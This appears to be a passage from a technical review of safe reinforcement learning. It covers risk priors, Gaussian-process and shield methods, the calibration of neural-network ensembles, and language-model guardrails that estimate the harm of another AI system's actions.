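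Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with a narrow bridge. Every move had a 4% chance of going in a wrong direction. The agent could see two steps ahead and calculated the risk over two steps. It started with one of three priors. The flat prior made every direction equally likely. The vague prior gave a count of 12 to the intended direction and 1 to each of the others, and the accurate prior gave 96 and 1, which matches the real probabilities when there are five actions. The table gives the number of successful crossings and of falls into unsafe states, averaged over ten agents with 500 attempts each, or 1,500 where stated:

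| Prior | Risk limit | Crossings (5 actions) | Falls (5 actions) | Crossings (9 actions) | Falls (9 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 33% | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| Flat (1,500 attempts) | 1% | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
| Vague | 33% | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| Vague | 1% | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
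| Ordinary Q-learning (1,500 attempts) | None | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

With five actions and a 1% limit, the agent with the accurate prior fell 14.4 times and the agent with the vague prior 0.5 times. An agent moving away from the water on a square next to it has a 1% chance of slipping in, and the estimate under the accurate prior matches this. Because 1% is within the limit, the agent with that prior regularly used such squares and sometimes slipped. Under the vague prior, the estimate is 6.25%. This overestimate made the other agent safer by keeping it one column further from the edge.

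The agent with the accurate prior kept to a risk limit that was too generous, so its results don't show that designers should prefer vague priors. The limit allowed a 1% risk at each decision, which adds up over a crossing of at least 22 steps, and the agent fell 14.4 times in 500 attempts, a rate of 2.9%. When Mitta and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.33%, this agent fell 1.1 times, crossed more often than the agent with the vague prior and learned a good route in half as many attempts. With nine actions, the vague prior lost its advantage. The agent using it fell 14.5 times and crossed only 17.6 times, possibly because the 1% limit was too strict for what it believed.

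The combination of a flat prior and a 1% limit failed for a different reason. When this agent first came within sight of the water, every action's estimated risk was far above the limit, so it had to take the one with the lowest mean risk. The estimates were all equal, so it chose at random. In the simplest case, with one unsafe neighbour out of five possible next states, if the agent stayed where it was and nothing happened, the estimated risk of staying fell from 1/5 to 1/6, while the risk of every untried action remained at 1/5. Staying now had the lowest estimated risk, so the agent chose it again, and each repetition lowered the estimate further. Mitta and colleagues found one square where an agent had done this until it happened to slip off. In the first 500 attempts, these agents crossed fewer than 30 times on average.

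With a looser limit of 33%, the agent with the flat prior no longer got stuck, but it fell in 54 times. An agent using ordinary Q-learning, which has no model of the risk, fell in many times more often. It also learned more slowly, because an agent that keeps falling in near the start seldom sees the bridge. These results are stronger evidence than tests in which the environment is drawn from the agent's own prior, because here the slip rate was fixed and two of the three priors were wrong about it.

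In a second test, the agent had to collect food in a maze while a ghost chased it. It started from a flat prior with a 33% limit. When it looked two steps ahead, it needed 311 games to reach a 75% success rate and lost 77 of them. When it looked three steps ahead, it needed 275 games and lost 68. Mitta and colleagues note that a longer horizon also raises every risk estimate, so looking further ahead may have helped only in the way a stricter limit would. Each figure comes from a single agent, and the difference of nine losses could easily be chance.

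### Testing a plan on every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues use a Gaussian process for systems with continuous states, such as a car or a pendulum. They judge a policy by its average total cost over an episode. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, this average is the probability of a fall, ρ(M, π). They want this average to stay below a limit d in the true environment in every episode, including the first.

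Ideally, the agent would check each policy in the worst plausible model, but a planner can't search through infinitely many functions to find it. Vignola and colleagues instead draw K functions from the Gaussian process before learning starts. Each function is a guess at how the system responds in every state. The agent may use a policy only if the policy stays within the limit by a margin in all K models. After every episode, the agent narrows its confidence band around the true function and clips the sampled functions to fit within it.

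This protects the agent if at least one of the sampled functions is within a small distance, ζ, of the true function everywhere. The agent doesn't need to know which one it is, because it respects them all. If each draw is close enough with probability p, then all K draws miss with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. To keep that below η, the agent needs

K ≥ ln η / ln(1 − p)

Vignola and colleagues use the value

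p = exp(−k × (B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

In this formula, k is the number of state coordinates and B is the assumed limit on how far the true function departs from the prior mean. The term φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function from the prior stays within ζ of the mean everywhere, so it grows as ζ shrinks. With B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and η = 5%, a system with one coordinate needs about 440 samples, and one with three needs nearly ten million.

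The required ζ can also be tiny. The margin has to cover the difference in cost between the true function and the closest sample, which can be as large as

ζ × √k × T² × C_max / σ

where T is the number of steps in an episode, C_max is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a system with one coordinate, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and a noise of 1 cm, a margin of 1 requires a sample that is within a thousandth of a millimetre of the true function everywhere.

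Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes, to match the amount of computation used by a rival method. They say that in practice their method needs far fewer samples than the theorem requires. For 30 samples to give 95% confidence, each would need a 9.5% chance of being close enough. The theorem explains why the method should work with unlimited computing power, but the evidence that it works with 30 samples comes from the experiments.

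The agent also needs a safe policy to start from. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy stays within the limit by some margin under every function that the prior allows. They say that without such prior knowledge, safe exploration is generally ill-posed because no policy could be certified as safe.

### Exploring only as much as necessary

The agent has to learn enough from its starting policy to find better ones. Vignola and colleagues require each policy to pass through states where the total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the policy with the highest expected reward already does so, the requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy meets the requirement, the agent has nothing important left to learn safely, and it settles on the safe policy that looks best. The researchers prove that the agent reaches this point after a finite number of episodes and that its final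 policy is nearly optimal, with high probability.

"Optimal" here means the best of the policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. If a car can take a bend safely either slowly or by drifting at high speed, but would crash at any speed in between, an agent that starts slowly will never discover the drift. The guarantee also covers only average cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit. If the limit is a 5% chance of an accident per episode, the agent may still have about a 50% chance of at least one accident over 14 episodes.

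In simulation, the agent had to swing up a pendulum without letting it spin too fast, and to balance a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far. It stayed within the cost limit in every episode on both tasks and earned nearly the highest possible reward. An agent that checked its policies using only the Gaussian process's mean prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks. All results come from five runs.

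Vignola and colleagues also tried other ways of sampling. One variant drew new functions from the posterior in every episode. On the cart task it slightly exceeded the limit, in one run out of five judging by the reported spread. Another variant drew a new outcome independently at every step, so no single model stayed fixed for a whole episode. The same kind of shortcut made the mean model fail at the gate, and the theorem doesn't cover it. But the variant caused no violations and earned the highest reward on the pendulum. Persistent errors in the model apparently mattered less on these two tasks than they do at a gate that never opens.

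For larger problems, the method uses an ensemble of neural networks, and the policy has to keep the cost within the limit in every network's predictions. In a test on a remote-controlled race car, this version had to drive around a pile of tyres. The controller made 60 decisions a second from 45 input numbers, with delayed measurements. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. After learning from recorded drives, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training.

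The sampling theorem has no counterpart for the ensemble, because nothing ensures that one of the networks is close to the true function. The hardware results come from three runs, in which someone returned the car to its start after each episode. A robot exploring without such resets would also have to find its own way back.

### A controller that can take over at any moment

Vignola and colleagues approve a policy for a whole episode, whereas a shield checks each action and replaces those that fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) combines a shield with a learned model of the environment. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region of states in which this controller can keep the system forever. Before the agent takes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and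 the backup controller then took over. The action passes if the system would very probably stay safe and return to the region within a set number of steps. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

The proof proceeds step by step from a start inside the region, where the backup controller can keep the system safe. Each approved action leads to a state from which the backup controller can very probably return. If the next action fails the check, the backup controller carries out the return approved in the previous check. If each check has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 10%.

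To compute such small probabilities, Goodall describes the predicted state at each future step by a normal distribution and calculates its mean and spread with formulas. The shield then checks that an ellipsoid around the mean stays within the safe states. With random simulations, confirming a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 runs without a failure for each action.

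The calculation is fast because it assumes that the true distribution is close to normal. Under a normal distribution, a margin of 3.7 standard deviations leaves out 1 case in 10,000. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any shape, would require 100 standard deviations. Goodall checked the shape empirically and found it broadly normal in most of the test environments. But a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 depends on the far tail, where such a check has the least data.

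At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test run in all ten environments. In seven of them, it had or tied for the highest average reward among the methods that were always safe. Methods that limit only the average cost sometimes earned more reward but were less safe. In one obstacle course, such a method scored 34.2, compared with 22.9 for the shielded agent, but violated the safety constraint in every run.

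Those figures describe the trained agent. Early in training, while the Gaussian process was still poorly calibrated, the shielded agent violated the constraints. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, so it doesn't cover this period, when exploration is most dangerous. Vignola and colleagues avoid the gap by requiring a starting policy that is safe under everything the prior allows. Goodall's shield can use an unverified learned policy, but it needs a backup controller and a region in which that controller is known to work. Establishing such a region is hard without already knowing how the system behaves nearby.

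The region was small for the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables. Goodall derived the robot's backup controller from the simulator's equations, and the shield overruled the learned policy at every one of the 1,000 steps. The robot stayed upright and collected the full reward for not falling, but it never hopped forward. Goodall suggests that a better backup controller could extend the region. How far a shielded agent can explore therefore depends on how much its designers already know about controlling it safely.

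### Asking someone who knows

A person may already know whether an action is safe, in which case the agent can learn about a danger from them without facing it. Mitta and colleagues mention earlier methods in which the agent hands control to an expert when the risk is too high, but object that experts aren't always available.

If the environment has no randomness, an agent can be guaranteed to stay safe while asking only a limited number of questions. Suppose a rover slides on slopes above some angle, and it knows only that this angle is a whole number from 1 to 20 degrees. It drives up a slope if all the remaining candidates imply that the slope is safe, avoids it if they all imply that it is unsafe, and asks if they disagree. The rover will never slide, and because every correct answer eliminates at least one candidate, it will ask at most 19 questions. If it can choose what to ask, it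 can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time and will need at most five.

With random outcomes, the agent can combine asking with the upper bounds of Bengio and colleagues. Suppose it acts alone only when the worst plausible model puts the risk at or below 1 in 10,000, and asks otherwise. If the set of plausible models contains the true one at all times with a probability of at least 99%, then 100 actions taken alone carry a total risk of at most

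1% + 100 × 0.01% = 2%

The designer has to add to this the risk of the actions the expert takes or approves. The sum is an upper limit on the harm. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result about the mentor in their setup, it doesn't show that the agent asks the expert less often over time.

How soon an agent can stop asking depends on how far each answer generalises. Suppose a field has 100 places that look alike, and each has an independent 1% chance of hiding a deep hole. An answer about one place gives no information about the rest. If the robot asks about half of them and enters the other half without asking, it has a 39% chance of falling into a hole. To keep the risk below 5%, it can enter at most five places without asking. Whatever algorithm it uses, an agent in such an environment must either keep asking forever or accept the risk.

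A helper who doesn't know whether an action is safe can still test it for the robot if a failure would hurt the helper less than the robot. At α just under 0.5%, the robot's upper bound on the risk of the one-step bridge dropped from 20% to 1% only after about 15 safe crossings. A person who can swim could make those crossings while the robot watches.

Asking also takes time. Moldovan and Abbeel give the communication delay with a Mars rover as 16.6 minutes. In that time the rover could drive about 20 metres at top speed, the width of one square on their map. If it had stopped to ask at each of its 15,000 steps, it would have spent 173 days waiting. Asking at one step in a hundred would have taken less than two days, so asking is practical if the rover can identify the doubtful steps. Vignola and colleagues' race car has 17 milliseconds between decisions. No person can answer that quickly,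 so in an emergency another controller would need to take over.

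## Neural networks as approximate posteriors

For their race car, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, so their sampling theorem no longer applied. Designers of agents that learn from cameras or many sensors usually work without such a theorem too, because nobody can compute an exact posterior over networks of a useful size.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses networks with about 120,000 weights each, small by current standards, to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart. Every setting of the weights is a separate environment model, so averaging over the posterior means integrating over 120,000 dimensions. Trying only two values per weight would take more than 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The agent also can't update the posterior by incrementing counters, because the posterior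 doesn't stay in any simple family of distributions. Even a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights would need over seven billion variances and covariances, and it would leave out all the distant settings that fit the data equally well.

Designers either train a few networks and treat them as a sample from the posterior, or train one network to output the posterior directly.

### A handful of networks

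Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. A year later Chua and colleagues used them for planning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), is the ancestor of most current versions. It works roughly like this:

1. Give several networks, usually five to seven, different random starting weights.
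2. Train each one to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance stands for aleatoric uncertainty. PETS also gives each network its own resampled copy of the data.
3. Simulate a proposed series of actions many times, drawing each next state from one of the networks.
4. Average the results to score the actions, and read the differences between the networks as epistemic uncertainty.

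*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formulas. For N networks with predictions f₁ to f_N,

mean(s, a) = (1/N) Σ fᵢ(s, a)

disagreement(s, a) = (1/N) Σ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − mean(s, a)‖²

If five networks predict that a robot will skid 14, 15, 15, 16 and 20 cm, the mean is 16 cm and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 4.4 cm², a standard deviation of 2.1 cm.

In step 3, PETS can either keep the same network for a whole simulation or pick a new one at every step. For the robot at the gate, this choice greatly changes the estimated risk. Suppose four of five networks predict that the gate always opens and one predicts that it never does. If each simulation keeps its network, the robot is stranded in 20% of them. If the network changes at every step, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

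To estimate a risk, the designer can simulate the policy in each network and average the results. If five networks give risks of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 14%, the estimate is 4%. This is the Monte Carlo method with only five draws. Even if the networks were true samples from the posterior, five of them would have a 77% chance of not including a model with a posterior probability of 5%.

The networks in an ensemble aren't true samples from the posterior. Training searches for weights that fit the data well, but doesn't ensure that they turn up in proportion to their posterior probability. For example, suppose a robot has taken 20 steps without slipping and fits a single slip rate by maximum likelihood. Every fit gives a risk of zero, whatever the starting value, and resampling the data doesn't change this because every resample also contains 20 safe steps. The posterior from a flat prior, however,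 has a mean of 4.5% and a 95% upper bound of 13.3%.

Large networks trained from different starting weights disagree on inputs far from their training data, because many settings of the weights fit that data and different starts lead to different settings. Ensembles work to the extent that these disagreements resemble those among networks sampled from the posterior.

Ensembles of neural networks remain the standard tool. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the PETS type of ensemble as the typical choice for agents that observe positions and speeds directly. Agents that learn from images mostly predict a compressed internal description of the scene, called a latent state, and developers have added ensembles to these agents too. Methods differ in how they use the disagreement between the networks' predictions. MOPO, a method for learning from recorded data,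 subtracts it from the reward, while MOReL puts a large penalty on entering any region where the networks disagree too much.

### One network that outputs the posterior

The alternative is amortized inference. The designer draws a model M from the prior, simulates a data set D in it, and adjusts a network so that it assigns more probability to M when it receives D. After millions of repetitions, the network has approximately minimised

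−E[log q(M | D)]

where q(M | D) is its output. The exact posterior gives the lowest possible value, because any other output adds the relative entropy between the posterior and q. The training is expensive, but each later posterior takes only one pass through the network, so the cost is spread over all its uses. Hence the name.

The network can also output a risk directly. If each simulation ends with one more step and the network is trained to predict whether the robot slips on that step, its best possible output is the risk given belief. With a flat prior, the network would learn from examples alone that the risk after s slips in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

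The network learns to approximate the posterior only for the kinds of data that appear in training, so it is least reliable on data showing that the robot has badly underestimated the danger. If the simulations use the confident Beta(1, 99) prior, a run of 20 trials with ten or more slips occurs about once in 580 million simulations, and a training set of ten million almost certainly contains no such run. The exact posterior mean after ten slips would be 9.2%, but the network could output any value.

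The method also needs a prior that the designer can simulate from. If the designer can only calculate the prior and the likelihood of a given model, a generative flow network can learn to sample models in proportion to the product of the two. Bengio and colleagues state their theorems for the exact posterior P, so either way the guarantees don't automatically apply to the learned approximation q. In the simplest case they mention, q puts all its weight on a single best model, which would lower the estimated risk for the one-step bridge from 2.9% to 1%.

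### The right order and the wrong size

Disagreement only has to rank predictions correctly by reliability if the designer just wants to avoid the least reliable ones, but estimating the probability of an accident also requires the amount of disagreement to be right.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both on RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. RWM-U's developers subtract disagreement from the reward. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. Disagreement predicted error better than assuming that later predictions are worse.

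The predicted spread was far too small. In a calibrated forecast with normal errors, 68% of true values lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. For the released version of RWM-U, the share was 16% after one step and 4.6% after 100 steps. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 after one step, by 31 after 100 steps and by 42 after 368.

Errors of this size make a risk estimate useless. Suppose the robot falls if its tilt exceeds the expected value by more than four predicted standard deviations. If errors are normally distributed, the predicted probability of a fall is about 1 in 30,000. If the real spread is 6.6 times as wide as predicted, the actual probability is 27%.

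Part of the problem is that RWM-U averages the five networks' predictions after each simulated step and feeds the average back to all of them. Suppose one network predicts a drift of 1 cm to the left per step and another predicts 1 cm to the right. If each continued from its own predictions, they would be 2 m apart after 100 steps, but because both restart from the average each time, they are never more than 2 cm apart. The mean model in the gate example has the same flaw.

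Singh therefore let each network continue from its own predictions, and also compared different kinds of ensemble:

| Ensemble, each network continuing on its own | Within one standard deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Released RWM-U, five networks | 33% |
| Five networks with a shared core, retrained by Singh | 42% |
| Three networks trained separately | 48% |
| Five networks trained separately (only four test sequences) | 60% |
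| Calibrated forecast | 68% |

The five networks in RWM-U are small output layers on one large shared core, which holds 89% of each network's weights. They can differ only in how they use the core's output, and if the core has lost some information, none of them can recover it. Separate networks did better, but they also had more weights in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

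A different fault affects the variance that each network outputs. RWM-U's code draws a sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

This is always smallest at σ = 0, however random the environment is, so training pushes the reported randomness towards zero. RWM-U discards this output when it trains a policy, but anyone who used it to estimate the risk of a fall would conclude that the robot's environment has almost no randomness.

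Correcting the spread afterwards helped only partly. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each number of steps on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. For the released networks, this brought the share of true values within one standard deviation back to roughly 68%, but after 100 steps only 84% were within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. Errors beyond two standard deviations, where accidents happen, were about three times as common as the corrected forecast implied. When Singh retrained networks and tested them on episodes they hadn't seen, the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 cases.

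The evidence comes from one robot with one gait and 200 seconds of data. Singh trained no policy, so we don't know how much the miscalibration matters in practice. RWM-U's developers never claimed that the spread was a calibrated interval. A constant error would matter little, because they could adjust the penalty's weight to compensate, but no single weight can correct for a factor that grows from 6.6 to 42.

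### Unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement is supposed to be most useful where the agent has little data. *UNIQ* (2026) calls it a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty in regions unseen during training, with low values on familiar inputs and high values on unfamiliar ones, though the scale varies by task. Vakalis (2026) is more doubtful in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*. Both papers cite the same 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues.

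Vakalis measured the correlation between disagreement and error for five predictors of a simulated running animal, all built on the same image-processing network. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. Disagreement can still be higher on unfamiliar inputs as a group without showing which of them have the largest errors, but an agent choosing between several unfamiliar actions needs to know which ones those are.

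Vakalis tried to improve on disagreement by adding a term for how far an input lies from the training data, with mixed results. The combined score ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the five predictors it was designed for. It did slightly worse when applied unchanged to two other types of model, with a correlation of 0.756 against 0.776 for one type and 0.388 against 0.417 for the other. Distance alone was a much weaker signal. All of these tests used one simulated task.

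Vakalis also tested whether models predict the effects of actions, which a guardrail needs in order to compare them. Vakalis applied several short pushes from the same starting state in the simulator and in the model, then compared the resulting differences in speed after five steps. Three models of one type contained enough information to recover the animal's current speed, yet their predictions of what a push would change were worse than predicting no change at all. The five predictors did not fail this badly, but they predicted almost no effect where there was a real one. In a separate comparison of five sizes of another model, the largest was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting how the animal would move, and performance collapsed when its predictions were used for planning. A low reward error therefore doesn't show that a model predicts the consequences of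 actions correctly.

### How networks come to agree on a wrong answer

Berger and colleagues found that disagreement between networks can shrink while the error stays large. They studied the latent-state model used in Dreamer, an agent that learns from images, and trained five extra networks to predict the model's next latent state. They simulated 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting points on four tasks.

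When an ordinary ensemble started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and the networks disagreed more and more. The latent-state model's simulations instead drifted towards regions that were common in its training data, whatever was happening in the real environment. For example, a simulated robot might start on an unknown kind of ice and be walking on ordinary floor a few steps later. All five networks were trained on many examples of ordinary floor, so their predictions agree there. The early steps may still show high disagreement, but an agent that looks only at the later ones will see no warning. If the familiar regions are also rewarding, the model overestimates the reward.

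Berger and colleagues based the finding about drift partly on inspecting two-dimensional plots, and they describe it as an observation, not a definitive result. Vakalis also saw imagined futures move towards the training data, but did not see the full pattern that Vakalis had specified in advance as evidence of attraction.

Networks can also agree because they share a limitation. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, separate uncertainty about a model's parameters from model inadequacy, meaning that no setting of the parameters is right. This is misspecification in the form in which it affects networks. Suppose a robot's stopping distance in metres is half the square of its speed, and every member of an ensemble can only draw straight lines. With plenty of data at speeds up to 2 m/s, every member settles on the line

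distance = speed − 1/3

At 4 m/s, they all predict 3.7 m, but the robot needs 8 m. Their disagreement is almost zero, and more data at low speeds will keep it there. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that only a more expressive model can remove such an error, and that using one may not be practical. Real networks can fit curves far better than straight lines can, but a network that doesn't receive a relevant input, such as the temperature of the road, has the same problem.

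Abbas and colleagues recommend having the network predict its own variance, because the predicted variance will be larger wherever the network's best fit is poor. In the example, that would reveal part of the problem at speeds the robot has tried. It wouldn't help at 4 m/s, where there are no data to show how poor the fit is. The method also requires a training rule that lets the variance grow, which RWM-U's rule does not.

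### Cutting off uncertain simulations

Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, relies less on the exact size of the disagreement between networks. As in other Dyna methods, the agent learns mostly from experience simulated in its own model. Dyna-SAuR trains a safety filter, which corrects the agent's actions, in regions where seven networks agree closely enough.

The method repeats four steps:

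1. Train the seven networks on all the real data collected so far.
2. Train the filter in simulation. It earns 1 point for each step on which the system is safe and the networks are sufficiently certain. If either condition fails, the filter gets a penalty of 100 points and the simulation ends.
3. Train the control policy, with the filter replacing any action it rules out by the nearest one it permits.
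4. Run the filtered policy in the real environment for 40,000 steps and add the results to the data.

The filter therefore treats an uncertain region the same way as an accident. Uncertainty can also build up over many steps that are each acceptable. When the total passes a second threshold, the simulation stops without a penalty, because anything simulated after that point would be unreliable training data. As real data come in, the region of agreement expands and the filter permits more.

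Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that must carry its pole close to the end of a track, and on a simulated two-legged walker that must not fall or jump too high. Over ten runs per task, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. On the cart task, no run had more than one failure. Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the safety methods on the cart task and about as much as the best of them on the walker. A similar method without any safety mechanism earned more on both.

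The failure counts exclude the first phase, which collects enough data for a locally accurate model. Eisele and colleagues collected theirs without safety constraints, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and four million for the walker, as many as in a hundred rounds of step 4. The comparison is fair because they gave the rival methods the same number of steps before counting failures, but a robot that started without data would have most of its falls in this phase. The data can instead come from logs of an earlier controller, if they exist.

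Safety in the model carries over to the environment only if the networks are accurate wherever they agree. Eisele and colleagues checked this for the first five rounds of one run on the cart. The error after one step was below 0.01 at every tested point inside the region of agreement, and the region where the model was accurate was considerably larger, so the threshold was cautious. However, the check covered only single steps. If errors of 0.01 all pointed in the same direction, they could add up to 1 over 100 steps, and the cart's goal is only 0.7 from the end of the track. The limit on total uncertainty is meant to prevent this, but it is based on disagreement and so can't detect an error that the networks share.

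In both test systems, the agent also observes the full state. The latent-state models that Berger and colleagues studied have to reconstruct the state from images, and with those models this kind of filter could wrongly treat drift towards familiar regions as a sign of certainty.

### What a survey of 163 works found

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works published up to September 2026. It separates evidence into four levels: a model's predictions, the plans made with it, the resulting behaviour, and safety during sustained operation. Success at one level doesn't imply success at the next. Singh's measurements concern only predictions, while the results for Dyna-SAuR extend to behaviour in simulation.

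Wang and colleagues conclude that existing work shows that overconfidence can harm planning, but doesn't establish calibration on rare hazards. That is unsurprising given how little data there is. Singh had only 200 seconds of walking, and an accident that happens once an hour has a 95% chance of not occurring in that time. Wang and colleagues add that good average calibration doesn't cover the plans an agent selects, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. They also found few studies that trace an error from a prediction to its consequence.

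### Language models that predict harm

A language model can estimate the risk of an action without an explicit model of the environment if someone describes the situation and the proposed action and asks for the probability of harm. As with amortized inference, the learning has already happened, so each answer takes little computation. But an amortized network is trained to approximate a posterior, using simulations drawn from a stated prior, whereas a language model first learns to predict text. Its estimate may therefore reflect how people write about an action more than how often the action ends badly. Bengio and colleagues mention language models as a possible source of a definition of harm, but add "perhaps unreliably".

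The guardrails for computer-using agents described earlier, such as SafePred, work in roughly this way, and their measured results are mixed. Checking whether such a guardrail's probabilities are right is much harder than checking whether it helps on average. To confirm with 95% confidence that actions rated at 1 in 1,000 are that safe, someone would have to carry out about 3,000 of them with no harmful results.

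The most ambitious plan for a harm predictor is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both would express their uncertainty explicitly. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in the same year to develop Scientist AI.

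The paper on bounding the true risk shows how such a guardrail would fit into guaranteed safe AI, a larger scheme by Dalrymple and colleagues. The scheme has a world model (which can be a distribution over hypotheses), a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks each action against both. The verifier would use the upper bounds on risk as its test. But the paper's experiment used 1,024 hypotheses, few enough to weigh each one exactly, so it tested the decision rule and not a neural network's approximation of the posterior, on which the plan depends. The later work on a disinterested predictor by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues does deal with such a network, but its accuracy claims hold only in the limit.

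The main objection, which a co-author of the bounds accepted, is that building the oracle is the hard part. The measurements in this section support it. Networks that predict a few dozen numbers about one robot already misjudge their own errors by factors of 6 to 40, whereas Scientist AI would need well-founded probabilities about open-ended actions in the world. Bengio and colleagues also leave the process for supplying data about harm to future work.

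Another objection is that developers will prefer systems that choose their own actions, because these will outperform systems that only answer questions (Gwern Branwen, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, 2016). This is a weaker objection to a guardrail, which is meant to work alongside an agent rather than replace it, though developers would still have to accept the delays and refusals.

A guardrail is also useful only if its mistakes differ from the agent's. Wang and colleagues warn that models which share data and internal representations can fail together, and that a model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates. If an agent and its guardrail each misjudge 1% of dangerous actions independently, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If the guardrail repeats half of the agent's mistakes, 1 in 200 gets past both. An agent and a guardrail trained on largely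 the same text may well be closer to the second figure.
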